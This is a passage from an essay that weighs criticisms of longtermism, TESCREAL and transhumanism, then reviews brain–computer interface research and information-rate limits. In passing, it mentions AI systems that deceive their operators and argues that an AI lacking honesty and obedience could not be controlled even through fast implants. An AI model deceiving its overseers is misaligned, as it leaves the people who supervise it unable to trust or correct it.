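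Effective altruists replied to the essay on their own forum. One found it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces extinction risk as much as work designed to reduce it, and said that Singer needed to explain why he thought it did. This seems right, since it would be a big coincidence if one programme were best at both. Another wrote that the warning about atrocities would count against other causes too. Someone could have told the young Singer that his concern for billions of farmed animals might one day justify violence, and he presumably wouldn't have given up. A third commenter answered that some moral views forbid atrocities on principle, while a utilitarian rejects them only because of their likely consequences. This is probably the best point in the exchange, as it suggests that the danger comes from maximising without limits, whether the beneficiaries live now or in a million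 years.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a different moral argument, aimed at effective altruism as well as longtermism. In her essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, which first concentrated on poverty in the global South and on factory farming. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes her as saying that effective altruists end up "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". On this view, moving money from AI safety to bed nets would not correct the main fault. In an April talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) discussed the help that philosophers give the AI industry.

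Crary may be right that political change would do more for poor people than charity does. But a child with malaria still needs treatment this week, whoever is to blame for the poverty around her. Campaigns to change institutions, like AI safety research, have large, uncertain benefits that nobody can measure well in advance, so someone who prefers such campaigns can't reject AI safety merely because its benefits are uncertain.

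The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have made the best-known case for strong longtermism. They think that in the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money, every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. Their reasons are that the future may contain vastly more people than the present, and that some things people can do now have a real chance of making a lasting difference to them. They also think that people ought to choose one of the nearly best options when the stakes are high enough, and that the stakes are high enough here. They conclude that people ought to choose what is nearly best for the far future.

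They argue that even if creating extra people isn't good, it matters how well people live if they are going to exist anyway, and today's decisions about AI might affect that for a very long time. They take more seriously the objection that their argument may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. As Thorstad showed, the benefits may also be far smaller than longtermists suppose if humanity keeps facing serious risks. The claim about duty is doubtful too. Most people agree that very high stakes can override a promise, but they may not think a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous benefit counts.

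A critic writing in Salon (2022) distinguishes "moderate" longtermism, which MacAskill defends in *What We Owe the Future*, from a "radical" version. The moderate version is hard to reject. Ozy Brennan points out in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that climate change will mostly harm people who don't exist yet, so anyone who accepts higher petrol prices to prevent it is already making a sacrifice for them.

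Singer's word "speculative" can describe either the beings who might benefit or the danger itself. Digital posthumans are certainly speculative, but people who worry about the danger consider it less so. Brennan notes that they usually expect advanced AI well before 2100 and that hardly any of them have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. They could still be wrong. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field began, and attributes this partly to vague basic concepts and partly to opportunism. But if the danger is real, its victims would include everyone now alive.

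A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves one life, which is close to the usual estimates. A billion dollars would then save 200,000 people. With eight billion people alive, the same money spent on AI safety would save as many of them on average if it cut the chance of everyone dying by

200,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025,

or one in 40,000. If years of life are what count, the cut has to be somewhat larger, about one in 27,000, because a child saved from malaria may have 60 years ahead of her and the average person has about 40.

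Nobody knows whether a billion dollars would make AI that much safer. The money might do far more or nothing, and it could make things worse if it funded research that helped companies build powerful systems sooner. Still, the comparison is close enough that a person who gives no weight to future generations could reasonably choose either option. The moral argument refutes the claim that 10³⁸ possible minds settle how to spend money today, but it doesn't show that people who try to prevent extinction are neglecting those who suffer now.

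Defenders also say that a small field may specialise. A charity for a rare cancer doesn't wrong hungry people by leaving hunger to others, and Singer seems to accept this when he welcomes some donations to AI safety. This argument is a good defence of the field but a poor one of strong longtermism, because that view, taken literally, implies that everyone who faces an important decision about money or work should put the far future first.

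### Whose values define a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticised the study of existential risk as researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that did much of it. They called the ideas on which Bostrom and others had founded the field the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism with strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that people ought to maximise total wellbeing, including by creating more happy people. Together, these ideas imply that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to realise it would be a catastrophe, and that humanity has an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure.

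Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't think this way. They cite a survey of philosophers in which only 23.6 percent identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were male. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because someone can reject consequentialism and still put the far future first, and people can share an association's views without joining it. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanism if asked.

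They argue that moral questions of this kind are unsettled, so it is risky to let one uncommon view decide what counts as a threat to everybody. They don't claim that an unpopular view must be false. They point out that Bostrom's definition puts permanent stagnation, however fair and sustainable, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. This doesn't make the two outcomes equally bad, but if value adds up across the galaxy, the difference between them is tiny compared with what humanity loses in both, a conclusion most people would surely find absurd.

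The philosopher Toby Ord tries to avoid the problem in his book *The Precipice* by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without specifying what that potential is. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know when they are safe until they know which futures to avoid. For example, anyone who counts a permanent dystopia as a catastrophe has to say what makes a society dystopian. They also ask who "we" are when Ord writes of steering humanity to safety. Transhumanists see slower technological progress as a threat, but other people may welcome it.

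Ord can rely on the cases where nearly everyone agrees. Hardly anybody wants a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would prevent most good futures on any view. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and think most people would want to avoid extinction, for various reasons. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Her view supports a great deal of work on AI safety, but not filling the galaxy.

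Values can affect policy without anyone noticing. Ord thought AI the largest source of existential risk over the next hundred years, yet Cremer and Kemp complain that he recommended research on aligned human-level AI instead of delaying or stopping its development. They note that researchers in the same field were often willing to ban dangerous experiments on viruses. One possible explanation is that a ban on virus experiments is easier to enforce. Another, they suggest, is that the techno-utopian future requires advanced AI but not more contagious viruses. That suspicion was fair in 2021, but it fits less well now that Yudkowsky and Soares, who share much of that vision of the future, are campaigning to halt AI development.

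Critics of longtermism don't represent the public either. A commenter in the forum thread *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism* observes that Émile Torres, one of longtermism's fiercest opponents, also holds a morality found mostly among academics and other elites. Torres has blamed a capitalist view of nature for the environmental crisis and, according to Asterisk, has called for slowing or halting technological innovation. People in poor countries who want electricity and better hospitals would probably not vote for that.

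Popularity is a poor test of a moral theory, because majorities have been wrong about slavery and many other things, and future people can't vote. Cremer and Kemp can agree with this and still want a wide range of people to help decide which risks are worth taking. A company that risks everyone's life to reach a posthuman future needs a better justification than its founders' confidence in that future.

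This seems to be the strongest of the five complaints, because it holds even if the longtermists' moral theory is correct. Cremer and Kemp propose a fairly easy remedy, which is to study the likelihood of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, and to study both separately from the question of which kinds of society are good. A researcher could then estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, and propose ways to reduce it, without taking a position on posthumans.

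### Ancestors in the eugenics movement

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmism adds settling space and re-engineering the universe to the usual transhumanist aims. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym while writing a paper together. In their Truthdig conversation, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they needed it because the same people kept appearing under several of the headings. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle.

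They argue that this bundle drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In Torres's account, early eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and some went on to imagine transcending the species. Genetic engineering and other new technologies later offered ways to change individuals directly, and organised transhumanism grew up around them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, claims that the racism, classism and ableism of early eugenics remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. According to DAIR, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups, and the people who build them talk about "safety" to evade accountability.

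The history is partly right. Julian Huxley, who named transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society, and his remarks about the "quality of people" were eugenic. The link to effective altruism is much looser. Torres mentions that Bostrom's institute shared office space with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which helps explain how ideas spread but is little evidence of what a donor to a malaria charity believes.

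To show that the attitudes persist, Torres cites leading longtermists who have approvingly quoted Charles Murray, notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres also cites a 1980s book in which Singer defended infanticide for some disabled babies. Gebru and Torres therefore see Singer as part of the problem, although he warned that longtermism could shrink present problems to nothing. Such examples deserve criticism, but they can't show how common the attitudes are or that they cause the harm done by AI systems, which companies might well build the same way for profit.

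Even an accurate account of an idea's origins doesn't show that the idea is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to find racial bias in algorithms. The forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of secular religion to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Rejecting views because of their dubious origins would rule out most views on both sides.

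Transhumanism's roots in eugenics are a reason to look for inherited mistakes. Someone designing a brain implant or choosing among embryos should ask whether "enhancement" just means becoming more like the designers, and whether a single scale of intelligence measures how well a life goes. Transhumanists usually answer that, unlike the old eugenicists, they leave the choice to individuals. Torres doubts that the choice would stay free in practice. That worry is serious, but it doesn't depend on transhumanism's connection to Huxley.

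### Yudkowsky and Andreessen under one label

Critics of the acronym TESCREAL often object that it groups Yudkowsky with Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Andreessen accepted the label, and for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023).

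Torres answers that the two camps imagine much the same future, in which people become digital and colonise space, and disagree mainly about the probability that AGI will kill everyone. Brennan partly accepts this, and compares the camps to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about so much that it takes an outsider, such as a medieval peasant, to notice that both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't special and that AI will largely determine the future. The term can help a newcomer see such assumptions.

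The acronym TESCREAL is much less useful for predicting what anyone will do. People who share an ideal can still disagree about whether pursuing it will end in disaster, and the label doesn't show whether a particular effective altruist wants to merge with AI. Globaia, in a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, adds that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all of the views, and that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to AGI, which is a more careful claim than people usually make with the word.

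James Hughes, the advocate of democratic transhumanism, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They returned to the subject in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast that asked what a futurism other than the "bourgeois" kind would look like. History partly supports them. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two British scientists who imagined remaking the human body in the 1920s, both became Marxists. Left-wing transhumanism is therefore not a recent public relations exercise, though its supporters have much less money than Musk or Altman to shape the technology.

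### A Trojan horse that wants to burn its cargo

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further than Gebru and Torres and calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, early effective altruists came out of an online subculture that had gathered around Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Pearce and others, and the movement's leaders used global poverty to make an older agenda respectable. Beard and Torres instead describe a movement that began with poverty and came to AI by comparing causes.

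Gleiberman has some good evidence about the transhumanists. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes advised them to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly distributed. That year, the Singularity Institute told donors that the Singularity was the most effective way to do good with a given amount of money. Effective altruists later made this language familiar.

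She says that transhumanists then found a better strategy, which was to warn about the technologies they wanted to create. She calls this "inoculation", because admitting a project's faults in advance can protect it from criticism. Some AI companies may well have benefited from this, since a firm that warns of extinction can seem responsible while it builds ever larger systems. But as an explanation of the whole movement, the theory is hard to test, because both praise of AI and warnings about it can be read as promotion. Yudkowsky's long public campaign to stop anyone from building superintelligence ought to count against it.

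Hughes's advice could also be sincere, since people who want a technology to benefit everyone have reason to say so in public. Gleiberman shows that transhumanists wanted to persuade philanthropists and adopted arguments that might persuade them. To show that effective altruism is a disguise, she would need evidence that its members' concern for poor people was insincere, and their donations to malaria charities suggest it was sincere.

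Many effective altruists work on global health or AI safety without any interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan describes people who spend their careers trying to prevent engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. He says that large funders such as Open Philanthropy usually divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that mostly help future people. Some effective altruists want to merge with machines, and the movement's leaders have promoted longtermism energetically, so critics have reason to see an influence.

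### Who would get to merge

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, questions whether ordinary people would have any part in the future that Altman once described. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and according to Torres he has signed up with Nectome, a company that offers to preserve brains for this purpose. Torres asks who would own the computers running the uploaded minds, and whether poor people would have a place on them. Torres answers "Obviously not", because the billionaires who run the technology industry already live behind gates, build bunkers and dream of moving to Mars.

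The bunkers exist. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as saying that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have bought some kind of "apocalypse insurance". This suggests that rich people would save themselves first, but it doesn't show that they would refuse to sell the same protection to others. Technology companies have usually made more money from billions of customers than from a few hundred.

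Ownership is the harder problem. An upload would depend on somebody else's computer for every moment of her existence, and couldn't give it up the way a person can throw away a phone. The computer's owner could raise the rent, slow her down, edit her memories or make copies of her to work without pay. If she had no legal standing, she could not object. Even someone with an ordinary implant would rely on the manufacturer to keep it working, and couldn't easily change supplier. A cheap product sold to everybody on these terms might be worse than an expensive one that only the rich could buy.

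Hughes wants governments to guarantee fair access. Cochlear implants, which send electrical signals to the hearing nerve, are a modest precedent. Public health systems in many rich countries pay for them, while most deaf people in poor countries do not have them. Hughes's programme could probably work within a well-run state, but nobody has a plan for extending it worldwide.

Torres also predicts that uploaded people would lose their separate identities in an "amorphous digital hive mind". Anyone who believes this has little reason to regret that the poor would be left out. The complaint about exclusion is consistent with this prediction only if exclusion matters because of what people who merged with AI could do to everyone else. A few thousand people who thought much faster than the rest might take over most of the economy and write its laws, whether or not their condition was enviable.

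Unequal access is therefore a reason to settle questions of ownership and legal rights before selling the technology, and to protect people who refuse it, but not an argument that merging is bad. It weakens the safety argument most, because that argument works only if most people can merge, and anyone left out would face both a superintelligence and a new ruling class.

### Whether suffering comes first

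The philosopher Magnus Vinding and others who hold suffering-focused views object to transhumanism's usual priorities for another reason. They think that reducing suffering, especially extreme suffering, matters more than creating happiness. Part of their case is that nobody is deprived when a happy being never comes into existence, whereas a person in agony has an urgent problem. On this view, it would be wrong to bring bliss to a trillion posthumans if that meant torment for a few.

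How much this rules out depends on how much extra weight suffering gets. If a future civilisation had a trillion beings and one in a million lived in torment, there would be a million victims. If each happy life counts as +1 and each tormented life as −100, the happiness comes to about 10¹² and the suffering to 10⁸, so a classical utilitarian would welcome this civilisation. Someone who gives suffering extra weight would welcome it too, unless they counted suffering more than 10,000 times as heavily as happiness. But someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject it even if it contained only one victim.

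The strictest version holds that no amount of happiness can outweigh torment. Since continued life will certainly include some torment, this seems to imply that a sudden, painless end to all life would be an improvement. Vinding doesn't recommend trying to bring that about. He stresses cooperation with people who hold other values, and an attempt would probably fail and cause terrible suffering. Many critics still find it hard to accept a theory that needs such practical reasons to oppose extinction. Milder versions, which give suffering a lot of extra but finite weight, avoid the problem and still demand much more caution than the usual transhumanist vision.

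Mind uploading calls for particular caution. An upload running at a million times normal speed would experience 114 years in an hour, and the computer's owner could copy a suffering mind as easily as a file. Preventing such suffering seems more urgent than creating as many uploads as possible.

Critics of transhumanism can't simply use this argument to support helping people now, though, because a suffering-focused view gives suffering the same weight whenever it happens. If the future might contain far more misery than the present, a follower of Vinding may decide to work on preventing cruel uses of digital minds in the 2100s instead of relieving today's famine. She would then be a longtermist with different goals from Bostrom's.

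David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, is a clear counterexample to the claim that transhumanism as such neglects suffering. He wants to use genetic engineering and drugs to end suffering in every creature that can feel, including wild animals. People would instead experience gradations of wellbeing, so they would still notice when something was wrong without being miserable. His plan does not depend on merging with AI. Pearce doubts that digital computers can be conscious, and if he is right, uploading would relieve suffering only by removing the person who suffers.

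A critic can reply that someone with chronic pain in 2026 gains very little from a project that may take centuries. That is true of most of Pearce's programme, but this is a complaint about timing, and it applies equally to many kinds of basic medical research. It also doesn't apply to some short-term work, since a transhumanist who wants to abolish pain has good reason to support better painkillers and an end to factory farming.

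Pearce isn't typical either. Gleiberman quotes the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who considered in 2006 whether feeding the starving was more urgent than curing ageing. De Grey answered that more than 100,000 people die each day of causes that hardly ever kill the young, and that the number of healthy years at stake favoured putting most effort into ageing. He was counting real deaths, so he wasn't indifferent to present suffering, but he treated the possible benefit of curing ageing as though it were as certain as the benefit of providing food. Twenty years later nobody has cured ageing, and food would have saved many children in the meantime. The charge of neglect fits this reasoning much better than it fits transhumanism as a whole.

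### A critic who takes long-term risk seriously

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They think that future people matter and that present governments should leave them a decent world. But they object to reasoning in which a small probability, multiplied by an almost infinite number of lives, overrides any concern about people's rights today.

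Loi and colleagues first argue that if everyone assumes superintelligence is inevitable, the debate turns to how to align it, and citizens never get to decide whether they want it. This is a good reply to Altman, but it doesn't work against Yudkowsky. They cite an article of his as an example of pessimistic determinism, but in it he calls for the world to shut AI development down, which he wouldn't do if he thought superintelligence was certain to come.

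Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but expert estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 are personal judgements about something that has never happened. They are right that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. But governments can't avoid guessing, because one that does nothing about a possible catastrophe is still acting on an unstated estimate of its likelihood.

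Loi and colleagues' most useful point is that human rights violations can weaken democracy, that weak democracies may fail to cooperate, and that a world that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. Longtermists may pay too little attention to such indirect dangers because they are harder to model than a single rogue system. Loi and colleagues call this path about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but they accept that it would take research to show that longtermists have this bias. If they are right, someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason to protect courts, elections and a free press.

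They conclude that the two outlooks will remain at odds as long as longtermists give overwhelming value to preventing unlikely extinctions. This is roughly fair as a description of strong longtermism, but too pessimistic about everyone else. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe within her lifetime at ten percent doesn't need infinite future generations to justify her job. She can also accept human rights as limits on what she may do to prevent the catastrophe.

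AlgorithmWatch's own work addresses present harms. It develops methods for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights, and investigates algorithmic discrimination and the conditions of workers who train AI. Before recent elections in Germany and Switzerland, it tested chatbots' safeguards against misinformation and found that the safeguards often failed to recognise regional candidates.

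Some measures would serve both purposes. A law that lets inspectors see a company's internal tests would help them find biased hiring systems and systems that deceive their operators. But an agency with ten inspectors would still have to decide how many to assign to each problem. AlgorithmWatch's principles don't specify a number, and any number based on the longtermists' calculations would depend almost entirely on guesses.

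## What laboratory results show about merging

Brain–computer interfaces have so far mostly helped people who can't move or speak. This clearly serves present welfare, although critics often describe merging with AI as a rich man's project that ignores people who suffer now. Whether such devices could ever make a healthy person a match for AI is a separate question. Laboratory results provide some evidence on that question, and on copying whole brains, choosing embryos for intelligence, and working alongside an AI without an implant.

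### From a neuron to a cursor

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which an electrode can detect if it is close enough. Silverman (2026) explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink's surgeons place the implant in the skull and use a robot to insert flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. To let a person control a cursor, the threads record from areas that control the hands and arms. Neurons there still fire when a paralysed person tries to move, although the signal never reaches the muscles.

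To set up the device, the user tries to move his hand in various directions while software records which neurons fire more for each direction. The software learns a rule that converts firing rates into cursor movements, then applies it many times a second. If the cursor drifts, the user sees the error and corrects it. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements, participants stop thinking about their hands after a few minutes and just think about where the cursor should go.

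Speech implants work similarly, but they record from areas that control the lips, tongue and throat. The user tries to speak, software estimates the attempted sounds, and a language model picks the most likely words. These devices mainly decode attempted movements, so they are far from being able to read whatever a person is thinking.

Writing to the brain means passing small currents through electrodes to make neurons fire. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that this stimulation can interrupt epileptic seizures, ease Parkinson's disease, and give the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch that improves his control. In October 2025, Holz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 26 of the 32 patients who completed a year with the PRIMA retinal implant saw meaningfully better. The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister had written in *The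 Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that everyone with a retinal implant remained legally blind, a claim that is now too pessimistic.

Writing information into the brain works best where the brain normally receives a fairly simple signal, such as a touch on a finger or a spot of light. Nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to give someone a fact or a good idea. Jiang also doubts that skills can be uploaded, because a pianist's brain activity fits her own hands, muscles and years of corrected mistakes. Copying it into another person wouldn't make him a pianist, though stimulation might help him learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could ever write purely factual knowledge.

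### Counting bits

Researchers compare interfaces by their information rate, in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can pick out one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possibilities, so someone who clicks the correct square out of 1,024 equally likely ones every second sends 10 bits per second.

Language carries less information than the number of letters suggests, because readers can guess much of it in advance. A character of ordinary English is worth only about one bit. With six characters to a word, including the space, speech at 150 words a minute carries

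150 × 6 × 1 / 60 = 15 bits per second.

A speech implant that a Stanford team described in 2023 reached 62 words a minute, or about 6 bits per second. That speed overstates its usefulness, because the software got nearly a quarter of the words wrong when choosing from a vocabulary of 125,000.

A fast cursor doesn't guarantee fast writing. On a keyboard with 30 equally likely keys, each press would convey log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. A person who controls a cursor at 10 bits per second could therefore press about two keys a second, or 20 words a minute. English text at that speed carries only two bits of information per second. Predictive text can recover some of the difference.

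### What patients can do

*Signal Generation, Acquisition, and Processing in Brain Machine Interfaces*, a 2021 review, reports rates below 3 bits per second for commercial implants and up to 0.5 for interfaces that read signals through the scalp. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink says that able-bodied people use a mouse at 8 to 10 bits per second and that several of its participants have matched that rate. One participant, Nick, exceeded 10 within his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

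These figures come from a company, describe its best users, and have not been independently confirmed. The comparison with a mouse also depends on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, ordinary mice reached only 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, and Brainfingers, which needs no surgery, reached less than 0.5.

Neuroscience News' *Investigational Brain Implant Restores High-Speed Communication* describes a system from outside Neuralink that assigns each letter to a particular movement of a particular finger. One paralysed participant typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6 percent of them wrong. The article says this rivals able-bodied typing, but an advanced typist manages about 120 words a minute. An earlier implant decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute. Physics World reports that a language model cut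 the share of wrong characters from 5.4 percent to 0.89 percent.

The highest published rate comes from *SONIC*, in which researchers played rapid sequences of pure tones to sheep. They recorded from the hearing area of the brain with an implant made by Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, and a neural network identified the tones from the recordings at over 200 bits per second. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics calls this more than 20 times the rate Neuralink first reported. The comparison is misleading because the sheep weren't choosing or expressing anything. The experiment measured how much information the hardware can carry, whereas a cursor test also measures how quickly a person can decide and act.

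| What was measured | Who was tested | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded handwriting, according to Zheng and Meister | A paralysed participant | 1.5 |
| Typing with attempted finger movements, from Neuroscience News | A paralysed participant | about 2 |
| Decoded speech at 62 words a minute | A participant with ALS | about 6, before allowing for errors |
| Best cursor control, from Tesla North | A Neuralink participant | over 10 |
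| Ordinary speech at 150 words a minute | Able-bodied people | about 15 |
| Tones decoded in *SONIC* | Sheep | over 200 |

Implanted electrodes don't always stay in place. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient's brain implant is partially 'retracted'* reports that some threads pulled out of the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, in the weeks after his surgery, and that his control of the cursor slowed. Only 10 to 15 percent of his electrodes kept working, compared with about 39 percent in the second patient, according to Popular Science. Better software partly made up for Arbaugh's loss. Tesla Mag reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink made further changes, and that the company claims the device caused no serious harm in any of them.

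Older implants have a longer record. Hahn (2025) studied 14 people who received electrode arrays between 2004 and 2019, and cites encouraging safety results from the same group. But a complication that seriously harms one person in a hundred would most likely not appear in a group of 14. A paralysed patient might reasonably accept such a risk, but it would be too high for a healthy person who wants to type faster.

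In November 2026 Neuralink announced that US regulators had approved the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted brain–computer interface. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling their muscles, become more independent in daily life. Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants but hasn't said how many this trial will include. Paradromics is further behind. In its first human test, which lasted about ten minutes, surgeons inserted its device into a volunteer's brain and removed it during an operation for epilepsy.

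These devices can already change lives. Arbaugh has gone back to studying neuroscience, and a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. Tesla Mag reported that in October 2026 a man who had lost his speech phoned his wife in a voice generated by his implant. He can also imagine the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on his computer. He gives a short instruction and the AI does the work, much as when someone talks to a phone. Neuralink nonetheless presents this as a preview of closer links with AI.

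### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister collected measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that human behaviour itself has an information rate of about 10 bits per second, which challenges Musk's view that bandwidth is the main obstacle to merging.

Estimates of human output in bits per second count only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, that means which key she presses, since pressing it harder or blinking doesn't change the text. At 120 words a minute, with five characters to a word and one bit to a character, she produces 10 bits per second. Professional players of the video game *StarCraft* also reach about 10.

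People seem no faster when they only have to take information in, so fingers and tongues aren't obviously the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. Specifying one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits. One record holder memorised an arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits per second.

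The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit information about as fast as the whole person expresses it. Nobody has fully explained why people express so much less than they take in, though part of the reason seems to be that they can attend to only one train of thought at a time.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it had, so a telephone would work just as well. They think people overestimate the speed of their own thoughts because they could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like being able to do them all at once.

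The figure of ten bits per second is approximate. The paper's table ranges from about 5 to 50 bits per second, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech at about 13 by one method and 39 by another. A perfect implant might therefore still make a person several times faster than she is at a keyboard, but she can already get much of that gain by speaking.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be "vastly higher" if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Those tasks matter most for Musk's claim, because nobody needs to send an AI the signals that keep them upright.

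Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has an obvious interest, gives a better defence of fast implants in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares them to a speed camera. A licence plate contains only a few characters, but nobody can read it with an eight-pixel camera. Similarly, software may need recordings from thousands of neurons to recover a few bits of intention reliably.

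He adds that people want more than efficient decisions. He imagines a game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right one if it shows a dog. Each decision conveys one bit, and a paralysed player could tell a robot "left" or "right", but most of the fun is in throwing the ball. Describing movement even crudely, using 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second, takes about 465 bits per second. This is a good reason to build better implants for people who want to control a limb or see their children's faces again, but not to think that such an implant would let anyone keep up with a superintelligence.

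Musk's supporters can also reply that every measurement so far comes from people using ordinary senses and muscles. As Jiang acknowledges, the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that nobody can yet read. The speedcubing result is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because the competitor also has to store what he sees.

Jiang doubts that such a stream would help much. The brain prepares words that a person never says and movements that she cancels. A better implant would detect more of these, but they only become her statements or decisions when she selects and confirms them, which takes time. If the software acts before she confirms, the system gets faster by guessing what she wants, which is the problem with Bashkansky's imagined working morning.

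A person can control something powerful at a low information rate, just as an owner can control a company while doing little of its work. Ten bits per second may well be enough to control an honest and obedient AI, but even a thousand probably wouldn't be enough to control one that lacked those traits.

### A ceiling on paper

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) models this limit formally. A machine can add any amount of processing capacity, but Kitamura assumes that any processing that determines whether a person really consents must take place in that person's own brain. The brain's capacity limits both this processing and the information the person exchanges with the machine. There is therefore a fixed limit on how much the person can decide for herself, however powerful the machine becomes.

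In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially, in proportion to *e*^(*kt*), so it eventually passes the ceiling. If the ceiling is *c* times ordinary human ability, the interface keeps its user competitive for an extra ln(*c*)/*k* years. For example, if AI doubled in ability every year and an interface made people ten times as capable, they would stay competitive for about 3.3 more years.

Kitamura prefers to combine the machine with brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The organoids would count as part of the person's brain and so raise the limit, though Kitamura assumes that larger ones also put the person's identity at greater risk.

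The model contains no measurements. It assumes that engineers could add organoid tissue almost without limit, which nobody has come close to doing, and it reduces intelligence to one number. But it is useful for identifying a point of disagreement. People can reject the assumption that creates the ceiling if they think a machine could become part of the person who consents, as Chalmers's view of gradual replacement would allow.

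### Copying a brain

Uploading would avoid the bottleneck between brain and machine, but the only complete brain maps so far come from very small animals. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 another team released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with roughly 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, around 600,000 times as many as the first fly's.

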